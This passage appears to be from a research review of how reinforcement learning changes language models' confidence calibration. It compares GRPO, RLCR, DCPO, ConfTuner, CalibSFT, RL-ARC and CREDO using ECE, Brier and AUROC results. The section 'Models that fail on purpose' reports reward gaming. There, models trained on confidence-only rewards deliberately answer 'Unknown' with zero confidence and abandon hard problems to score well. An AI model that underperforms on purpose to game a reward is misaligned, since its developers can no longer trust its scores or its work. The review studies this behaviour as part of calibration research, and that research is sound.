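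Both methods used the correct answers to the same questions, so the experiment doesn't compare outcome labels with static text. The methods also differed in several ways at once. SFT trained on the given answers with log loss, which scores the probability the model assigns to the answer, while GRPO trained on the model's own attempts with a reward that didn't depend on confidence. Only the GRPO models wrote out reasoning, and they trained for 20 passes through the data instead of five. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions. The experiment does show that correctness labels don't produce calibrated token probabilities by themselves, because the loss and the format of the answer also matter.

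Since the models were overconfident from the start, the experiment also can't show what GRPO would do to a calibrated one. Yaldiz and colleagues expect the same result, partly because the answer token would still copy the reasoning and each rewarded answer becomes more probable, but they leave testing this to future work. By contrast, Müller and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasoning models, which belong to the same family, kept their token probabilities spread across several options. Prompts and the length of the reasoning, which the GRPO runs limited by capping each response at 256 tokens, may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

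Their remedy applies GRPO to the reasoning and a separate loss to the answer token. If the answer is right, the loss pushes the token's probability toward 1. If it is wrong, the loss pushes the probabilities toward an even split among the options. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 14.8 to 10.6 at a cost of 1.4 points of accuracy, and on OpenBookQA it did better than SFT on both measures, with an accuracy of 95.6% and an ECE of 1.8. The targets are not quite those of a calibrated model, however. With $K$ options and a success rate of $p$ on questions the model can't tell apart, this loss is lowest at a confidence of

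$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

For a safe-or-unsafe judgement that is right 70% of the time, the result is 0.85. The method reduces overconfidence but has some built in.

A simpler correction is to adjust the model's confidence after training. Yaldiz and colleagues fitted a recalibration curve to the GRPO models' confidence on some of the moderation data, and the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on XSTest fell from 13.5 to 1.6. The curve could have achieved this simply by lowering the model's confidence to the average success rate.

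### Confidence rises during GRPO

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence as they trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, on competition mathematics using GRPO. On AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems with eight answers sampled for each, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end the model's confidence was nearly the same for every answer.

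They explain the rise with a proof that, unless something keeps the outputs varied, maximising correctness puts all the probability on one correct response. This claim is too strong as stated, because a mixture of several correct responses earns the same reward. Certainty is a problem when the model can't tell which questions it will get right, as in the two-option example, but not on questions that it always gets right.

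Averages over their five mathematics tests show what happened to calibration.

| Confidence measure | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Written number | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Written number | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell again, but by less than accuracy rose, as in the smaller multiple-choice experiment. AUROC is a clearer sign of damage because a general rise in accuracy doesn't automatically lift it. By that measure, the model's written confidence became less informative on all five tests and ended up barely better than chance. Some of this decline may reflect which problems the model still got wrong after training, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot than the original ones. GRPO also doesn't always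 make confidence less informative. On three programming tests in the same paper, AUROC rose after GRPO, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on one version of LiveCodeBench.

Ma and colleagues also report that positive calibration error, which adds up only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, this error is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet the ECE of the same trained model is 0.248. The rise in average confidence is easier to interpret.

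Their remedy, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get the usual reward for correctness. The tokens after it get a separate reward for being close to a target, so a poor confidence estimate doesn't make the reasoning before it less likely. The researchers argue that improving accuracy and correcting confidence otherwise interfere with each other. If an overconfident model's surer responses are more often right, lowering its average confidence means making those responses less probable, which reduces accuracy.

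The target is a weighted average of the attempt's result and the success rate across all attempts at that question. With equal weights, if the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, the target is 0.875 for the successful attempts and 0.375 for the failed ones. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. In the same comparison, RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, had an ECE of 0.139 but lower accuracy, at 56.5%. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

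DCPO measures closeness by absolute difference, which is not a proper score. If the model can't distinguish its six successes from its two failures, it gets the highest reward by stating 0.875 every time, although its success rate is 0.75. Using only the group's success rate as the target would remove this incentive but would also give every attempt at a question the same target. That version did worse in the experiments, with an ECE of 0.209.

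### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

The main contrary evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six question sets and chose one of ten phrases for its confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". By the researchers' count, the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at nearly the same accuracy. The published results for two of the six reasoning models are identical to the last digit on every question set, probably because of a copying error, so there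 may be fewer than 36 independent comparisons.

The gain came largely from the reasoning the models wrote before answering. When Yoon and colleagues removed the alternatives and backtracking from R1-Distill's reasoning on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the model's discussion of its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. They also gave ordinary models three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning in the prompt, without any training. ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4-32B and by smaller amounts for the other two models.

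If a prompt can produce most of the benefit, the benefit isn't good evidence that the reward works. The reasoning models also differ in how they learned to reason. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, classify R1-Distill as a product of SFT. Its developers trained it on static text written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Its good result on TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence of how correctness-only reward affects the model that receives it.

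The results also depend on how models are asked to state their confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of one of ten phrases, the reasoning models no longer had a lower ECE in three of the four pairs on NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions, but they still had a higher AUROC in all four. Slow reasoning thus seems to improve a model's ability to tell which answers are doubtful more reliably than it improves the accuracy of its stated confidence.

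Tu and colleagues tested some of the same models on hard factual questions and found a different order. They calculated ECE from stated confidence, using only the questions that every model in a group had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT on reasoning) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
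| RL-Reasoning-32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Here R1-Distill is slightly worse calibrated than the instruction-tuned model it beat on TriviaQA. Both numbers are so high because the questions are hard. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill rarely claimed less than 55% confidence on TriviaQA, and a model that did the same on questions it gets right 17.5% of the time would have an ECE of at least 0.37. The reversal may have more to do with declining to answer than with difficulty. The instruction-tuned model could express doubt by not answering, which it did 2,492 times, whereas every model in the TriviaQA comparison had to answer and choose a phrase for its confidence.

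DeepSeek-R1 is the best counterexample to the claim that rewarding correctness inflates stated confidence. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, its accuracy was 7 points higher and its expected calibration error was 18 points lower, so its average stated confidence was probably about 11 points lower. However, the two models differ in much more than the reward, and at 32 billion parameters, the model trained by reinforcement learning was about as badly calibrated as the instruction-tuned one.

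Most of the conflict between these studies comes from their comparing different things.

| Study | What it compares | Confidence measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues | One model before and after GRPO | Answer token | Falls, with accuracy | Not reported |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | One model before and after GRPO | Answer probability and written number | Falls, with accuracy | Falls |
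| Yoon and colleagues | Instruction-tuned and reasoning models | One of ten phrases | Usually lower for reasoning models | Usually higher for reasoning models |
| Tu and colleagues | Instruction-tuned and reasoning models | Stated confidence | Higher for Qwen, lower for DeepSeek | Not reported |

Long reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, while a correctness-only reward makes the model more confident in its answers. DeepSeek-R1 could well have gained more from the reasoning than it lost from the reward. The two before-and-after studies are better evidence about the reward because each follows a single model through training. In both, confidence rose only modestly, but it was already much too high before training.

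### Flaws in the measurements

Tu and colleagues argue that published gains from RLVR are often exaggerated, and two of their criticisms also apply to calibration. The first is that researchers compare models that attempt different numbers of questions. When a model stops declining hard questions, it gets most of them wrong, and these extra answers can change its ECE even if its confidence on every other question stays the same. Tu and colleagues recommend reporting how many questions each model declined and comparing calibration only on questions that both models attempted.

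The other concerns tests that may have leaked into the training data. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test, it produced the correct final answer 58% of the time, but it never did so on AIME 2025, which came out later. Qwen3-14B-Base had almost the same results. A model that has memorized the answers can be both confident and correct, so leaked tests make it look better calibrated than it would be on new problems. Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen model and included MATH-500 in their averages. After GRPO, the model's ECE based on token probabilities was 0.054 on MATH-500 and 0.469 on AIME 2025. Most of that gap is probably because AIME 2025 is harder, but memorization may account for part of it.

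Results on small tests are noisy. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can change accuracy on AIME by three to five points. ECE would change by about as much for a model that is nearly certain of every answer.

### Fewer refusals

Overconfidence also shows when a model answers a question that has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward, using PPO instead of GRPO. They then gave the models problems with a missing or contradictory condition, such as a question about the length of a speech that doesn't say how fast the speaker talks. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30%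 before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the same test set. Its refusals of unanswerable factual questions also rose, from 9% to 99%, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on ordinary problems fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a small competition set. The smallest model, trained on the same mixture, declined only 4% of the unanswerable problems.

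Most of the models used "I don't know" once it could earn a reward. But the experiment doesn't measure calibration, because noticing that a problem lacks a condition is different from estimating the chance of solving a complete one. Shi and colleagues also didn't test the models on factual questions that do have answers, so the 99% could be partly because the model now declines factual questions in general. A check of their synthetic problems found that about 13% didn't meet the criteria for being unanswerable, so training may sometimes have rewarded a model for declining a problem it could have solved.

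### When people supply the reward

Human preferences can cause overconfidence more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward predicts which answers people would choose. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model gets a higher reward for sounding sure, whether or not it is right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by calibrating the reward. Yaldiz and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which training on preferences tended to make token probabilities less calibrated. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) had this effect on Mistral-7B.

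Unlike human raters, an automatic check of a mathematical answer does not favour confident wording, so any rise in written confidence under RLVR has to be a side effect of something else. To correct overconfidence, a developer using human ratings has to stop the reward from favouring confidence, while one using automatic checks has to add a reward term that depends on confidence.

The difference also affects how to interpret the experiments above, because instruction-tuned models have usually had some preference training before researchers apply a correctness-only reward. Part of the overconfidence found after RLVR may therefore come from that earlier stage. If a model starts at 97% confidence, the new reward can raise that by at most three percentage points.

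### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would start with a model that has had only next-token pretraining, such as the base version of Qwen3-8B, which Nakkiran and colleagues found well calibrated when it answered mathematics problems directly. Four copies would train on the same questions and labels, two using GRPO with a correctness-only reward and two using log loss on the correct answer. In each pair, one copy would answer at once and the other would reason first. The log-loss copy that reasons would write its own reasoning, and the loss would apply only to the answer that follows. A fifth copy would train using GRPO with the labels shuffled among the questions, to show how much a model's confidence rises from training on its own outputs alone.

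The researchers would test each copy on problems published after the model's pretraining, drawing the same number of samples from each. They would record token probability, agreement among samples and written confidence, and compare Brier scores and AUROC between checkpoints with similar accuracy. A separate test would let the models decline to answer.

If GRPO pushed confidence above accuracy even when the model answered without reasoning first, the reward would be responsible. If the answer token became overconfident in both copies that reason first, regardless of loss, the reasoning format would be responsible. If agreement among samples stayed calibrated while the answer token's probability went to 1, the model would still have usable information about its own uncertainty, and developers could recover it by sampling more than once.

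## Does scored confidence reflect self-knowledge or just lower numbers?

Calibration rewards reduce expected calibration error (ECE), but they may not teach a model anything about itself. If a model claims 97% confidence in nearly every answer and gets 60% of them right, almost any reduction in its stated confidence will make it look better calibrated. It could learn, without recognising any of its own errors, to hedge on everything or to report its average success rate every time, as an agent might before each task.

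AUROC can reveal both habits, since a model that always gives the same number scores 0.5 whatever the number is. Testing on new tasks can also reveal them, because a success rate learned on one dataset will usually be wrong for an easier or harder one. A model that assigns 50% to every answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions, because it is always off by 0.5 and the score squares the error. A trained model that scores above 0.25 on new questions is therefore doing worse than this constant baseline.

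### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it. They compared RLCR with a correctness-only reward and with several ways of estimating confidence in the correctness-only model's answers. Two of these were separate classifiers built from Qwen2.5-7B, one trained with log loss and the other with squared error. A third, a probe, used the answering model's internal activity to predict whether each answer was right. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

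| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + log-loss classifier | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| + squared-error classifier | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
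| + probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| + answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The sceptic has a good case on HotpotQA. The RLCR model got 62.1% of its answers right, and always stating that figure as its confidence would give it a Brier score of 0.235. More than four-fifths of the improvement in Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, could therefore have come from stating one well-chosen number for every answer. The model's AUROC of 0.69 shows that it did more than repeat a number, but ranking answers by the correctness-only model's answer tokens gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72, without any reward for confidence.

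A model's confidence can also discriminate well between right and wrong answers just by tracking how hard the questions are. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for correctness on a similar version of HotpotQA, and it got 63% of the easy questions right, 42% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. If the three levels were equally common, confidence based only on a question's level would reach an AUROC of 0.69. That confidence would be useful, but it couldn't distinguish a right answer to a hard question from a wrong one.

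The evidence that RLCR's confidence reflects self-knowledge is stronger on the six unfamiliar datasets, which don't offer the clue of a missing paragraph. Its ECE there was 0.21, close to the log-loss classifier's 0.24. If RLCR had only learned to give lower numbers, their AUROC should have been similar too, but RLCR reached 0.68 and the classifier 0.58. RLCR was also the only method in the table to beat the 0.25 yardstick on unfamiliar questions.

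Training on mathematics produced a weaker result. After 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, but the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR only 0.67. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.28. The researchers also tried a short SFT stage before RLCR, using 500 of the base model's solutions with discussions of their uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. Adding this small amount of static text raised AUROC above what outcome feedback alone had achieved, to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on unfamiliar subjects, but accuracy on the unfamiliar subjects fell considerably, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

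### Other groups' runs of RLCR

Several other groups have since trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. The table shows the original results alongside those from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. All results are for unfamiliar subjects, which differ between studies.

| Study | Model and training questions | AUROC, base | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, RLCR | Brier, RLCR |
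|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Lee and Lee | R1-distilled Llama-8B, Big-Math | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
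| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

RLCR discriminated better than the base model in all seven runs, so it did more than lower the model's confidence. But the gain was 0.04 or less in five of them, and the original HotpotQA run is an outlier and the only one of the seven with a Brier score below 0.25. In the third row of results by Lee and Lee, correctness-only training lowered AUROC from 0.65 to 0.55, while RLCR raised it to 0.66, so most of RLCR's advantage over correctness-only training came from avoiding that drop.

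Damani and colleagues report two further checks that a model would fail if it always stated the same confidence. When a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts, only one can be right, so its confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. A model that always said 60% would reach 1.2 with two answers and 1.8 with three. After RLCR, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 1, though by less than after correctness-only training. The second check was a vote among several answers, with each weighted by its stated confidence. This beat an ordinary majority vote on average across seven datasets, which it could not have done if the weights were all equal.

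### The reward and the written analysis

Damani and colleagues tested the trained models with and without the written analysis of uncertainty to separate its effect from that of the reward.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | Brier, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
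| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Most of the drop in ECE came from the reward. The comparison doesn't include AUROC, but the Brier scores suggest that the analysis matters for discrimination. Without the analysis, the RLCR model scored 0.23 on HotpotQA, about what a model with its 61.7% accuracy would get by saying 62% every time. The model may use the analysis to work out which of its answers are doubtful. That would also help explain why the classifiers, which judged each answer without writing anything first, did worse on unfamiliar questions. The test is limited, however, because the RLCR model had practised writing the analysis throughout training, so leaving it out put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

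### Training the confidence alone

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) train a model by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the logarithmic score. They report that its calibration became much better on factual questions and also improved on tasks it was not trained on. They take this as a sign that the model acquired a general awareness of its confidence, the claim the sceptic disputes.

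*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests this question fairly cleanly with an adapted version of an existing method. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness-only reward, then stopped training its reasoning and trained only its stated confidence. Accuracy on eight unfamiliar datasets hardly moved, from 43.9% to 43.7%, so changes in the answers can't explain much of the improvement in the confidence scores. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.515 to 0.240. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose from 0.642 to 0.699.

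The model had therefore learned something about which answers to doubt, and some of this carried over from mathematics to general questions. But its Brier score on those questions was 0.251, no better than if it had said 50% every time, because errors in its level of confidence cancelled the benefit of ranking its answers. Kadavath and colleagues' models also stated the wrong level of confidence when they moved from trivia to arithmetic.

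### The same labels without reinforcement learning

The classifiers that Damani and colleagues tested learned from the same kind of outcome labels as RLCR. On familiar questions, they came close to RLCR after training on HotpotQA and discriminated better than it did after training on mathematics. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use such labels to train the model's own written number, again without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, and the method reads the probability $q_i$ that it would write each whole percentage $i$ as its confidence. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

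$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 90% or 10%. The loss is then $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$, and training lowers it by making 10% more likely. RLCR estimates this average squared-error term by sampling numbers one at a time, while ConfTuner calculates it exactly for an answer the model has already given. Of the four differences between static text and traces, ConfTuner shares three with RLCR (the model's own answers, known outcomes and scored confidence) but uses a different loss.

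Li and colleagues tested a method that needed only 2,000 HotpotQA answers and four minutes of training on four graphics processors. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the four datasets not used in training, the models' average AUROC rose from 0.52–0.60 to 0.65–0.68, and average ECE fell for all three. The tests differ from those in the RLCR experiments, but the gains are as large as most of RLCR's, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem necessary for improvements in confidence to transfer to new datasets.

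One of these results supports the sceptic's worry. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of inference, Ministral-8B's ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.182 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51. Its confidence scores moved closer to its accuracy but still didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Li and colleagues have better evidence, because they tested whether the training carried over to words. After training Llama-3.1-8B on percentages, they asked it to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Average AUROC across the five datasets was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model. If training had only made smaller numbers more likely, it shouldn't have improved the model's choice among three words. The researchers also passed the answers with the lowest confidence to GPT-4o, a stronger model, for correction. Accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher than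 when they used the untrained Llama to select the same number of answers.

However, a model can learn to spot doubtful answers without self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, using labels that recorded whether GPT-4o had been right. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, against 0.595 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Most of the difference came from StrategyQA, and the gap was below 0.02 on each of the other datasets. GPT-4o had received no such training, which put it at a disadvantage. Still, a different model trained on outcome labels rated the answers at least as well as the model that produced them. Much of what these methods teach may be how to recognise a hard question or a weak answer, whichever model wrote the answer.

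### CalibSFT and stock numbers

Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to write numbers that it almost never tries. The problem that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sets out to solve is that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to training problems. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of writing a particular number, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all numbers, the push toward that number is

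$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A model might have a 40% chance of answering a question correctly but state its confidence as "95%" 99 times in 100 and "40%" once. The push toward "40%" would then be 0.003. If it stated the two equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

After RLCR, the model still relied on a few high numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper also reports that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, which seems inconsistent with its final mathematics results, where AUROC is 0.824 for RLCR and 0.719 for the base model. A model can still learn to use confidence numbers it rarely writes, since the same formula determines the average training update in ConfTuner, which made rapid progress with 2,000 examples.

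The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised training stage before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on the question. If the model solved a problem in 60% of its attempts, the target was 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. They chose equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model would train on the whole range. The model learned to state the target after every answer but to reproduce the reasoning only from right ones.

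On unfamiliar subjects, this stage alone lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. Judged by ECE alone, the model improved, but it had become worse at telling which answers to doubt. Its Brier score of 0.292 was also worse than the yardstick. On mathematics, the subject it had trained on, AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.799.

The paper attributes the result to the limited generalisation of supervised training, but ConfTuner is also supervised, and its AUROC rose on new tasks. The way CalibSFT uses its targets may be part of the cause. Next-token loss teaches a model to reproduce the mixture of targets it sees. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the problem above, it minimises this loss by writing 0.8 in 60% of cases and 0.3 in the other 40%, more or less at random. The average of 0.6 is correct, but the scatter adds 0.06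 to the Brier score and makes the ranking noisier. ConfTuner's loss would favour writing 0.6 each time.

CalibSFT worked better as preparation for reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar subjects, starting RLCR from the CalibSFT model instead of the original raised AUROC from 0.694 to 0.713 and lowered ECE from 0.312 to 0.182 and the Brier score from 0.311 to 0.232. All three measures also improved with four other reinforcement learning methods. The supervised stage seems to have given the model a wider range of confidence numbers to use, which the later training then connected to its answers.

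### Models that fail on purpose

The clearest example of a good calibration score without self-knowledge is a model that always answers wrongly and says that its answers are wrong. Tan and colleagues produced such models by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards. The table shows accuracy on some of their tests. The modified HotpotQA lacks some paragraphs, and DeepMath is a set of hard math problems.

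| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | Ordinary HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
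| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Original penalties, averaged | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

When the reward scored only confidence, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. By the end of training with a reward it could game, the model might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Calibration scores therefore mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

Adding a reward for correctness helped only when it was large enough relative to the penalty. When the penalty was twice the squared error, the model lost about 16% of its correct answers on the easy questions of the modified HotpotQA and 54% on the hard ones, which fits the prediction that giving up earns more reward where success is unlikely. On DeepMath it gave up completely. But the same reward did almost no harm on ordinary HotpotQA, so models don't always exploit a reward that can be gamed. RLCR,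 which should be safe in theory, stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset and difficulty level.

Accuracy was also lower with one safe reward, the average of the original penalties, even though the model could gain nothing by failing on purpose. It got 33.1% of easy DeepMath problems right, against 53.1% with the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how stable the training is. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove gaming on its own, and the replies of "Unknown" are stronger evidence.

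Their experiments also show that the choice of reward can easily change the general level of confidence. The models generally became less confident when the rewards went from punishing underconfidence more to punishing overconfidence more. A change in average confidence after training may therefore reflect the reward as much as the model's knowledge.

### A second number for the reasoning

Lee and Lee keep written confidence but ask for two numbers, one for the answer ($c_a$) and one for the reasoning behind it ($c_r$). Their method, RL-ARC, starts from RLCR's reward and subtracts

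$$\lambda_1 (c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right,} \qquad \lambda_2\, c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. A right answer thus earns most when the two numbers agree, and a wrong one costs extra if the model trusted its reasoning.

On unfamiliar subjects, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC was 0.54 with both. This is close to what the sceptic predicts. The penalty on wrong answers accounts for the lower ECE. That penalty alone gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.53, while the penalty on right answers alone gave 0.21 and 0.55.

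The combined reward even pays a model to understate its confidence. With equal weights $\lambda$, a model with success probability $p$ that chooses both numbers to maximise its expected reward will state

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the reward favours a stated confidence of 40% when the chance of being right is 50%. Since these models are overconfident on new subjects, a reward that favours low numbers will tend to lower ECE there whether or not the model has learned anything more about its answers.

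The results for Qwen3-8B are harder for the sceptic to explain. AUROC rose from 0.66 with RLCR to 0.69 with RL-ARC on unfamiliar subjects, and from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics. The second number may help a model that can already partly judge its own reasoning, though two models are too few to establish that.

### Reading confidence without writing it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that part of the problem is having the model write its confidence as a number. The model samples this number, so the same answer can receive different numbers on different attempts. If it writes 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, its expected Brier score is 0.04 worse than if it always wrote 0.7. The written numbers also cluster around a few values. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, models trained with GRPO, RLCR and DCPO each used the equivalent of fewer than ten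 equally common values, so many right and wrong answers shared the same number.

One test of how much information the sampling hides, which requires no further training, was to replace each written number with the average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the model trained only for correctness from 0.775 to 0.864, and that of the RLCR model from 0.831 to 0.852. RLCR no longer led in discrimination, although the correctness-only model's ECE remained slightly higher, at 0.192 against 0.163.

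That supports a moderate version of the sceptic's view. The model trained without a calibration reward already had the information it needed to rank its mathematics answers, and RLCR helped mostly by getting that information into the written number. This is hard to reconcile with what Ma and colleagues found, which was that GRPO made written confidence in mathematics less informative. Their model had the same architecture and size, so prompts and training details probably explain the difference. The averages also vary by about 0.02 between training runs, which is too much to tell which of the two models ranks better.

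Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO, doesn't ask for a number. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads the model's confidence from their probabilities at the end of the response:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{H})}{P(\text{H}) + P(\text{L})}$$

This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly by calculating how each network weight affects it. CREDO trains the answer with reinforcement learning and $c$ with supervised squared error. It also counts attempts with surprising results more heavily, such as a failure at high confidence, and reports that this improved accuracy.

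After training on programming, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117 and a Brier score of 0.142 on mathematics, compared with 0.170 and 0.186 for RLCR. When each model was trained on mathematics and answered only the 80% of mathematics questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 96.2% right and RLCR got 91.0%. Part of that lead comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy. But CREDO also had 372 possible cut-offs, compared with 15 for RLCR, so a user could choose much more precisely how many doubtful answers to reject.

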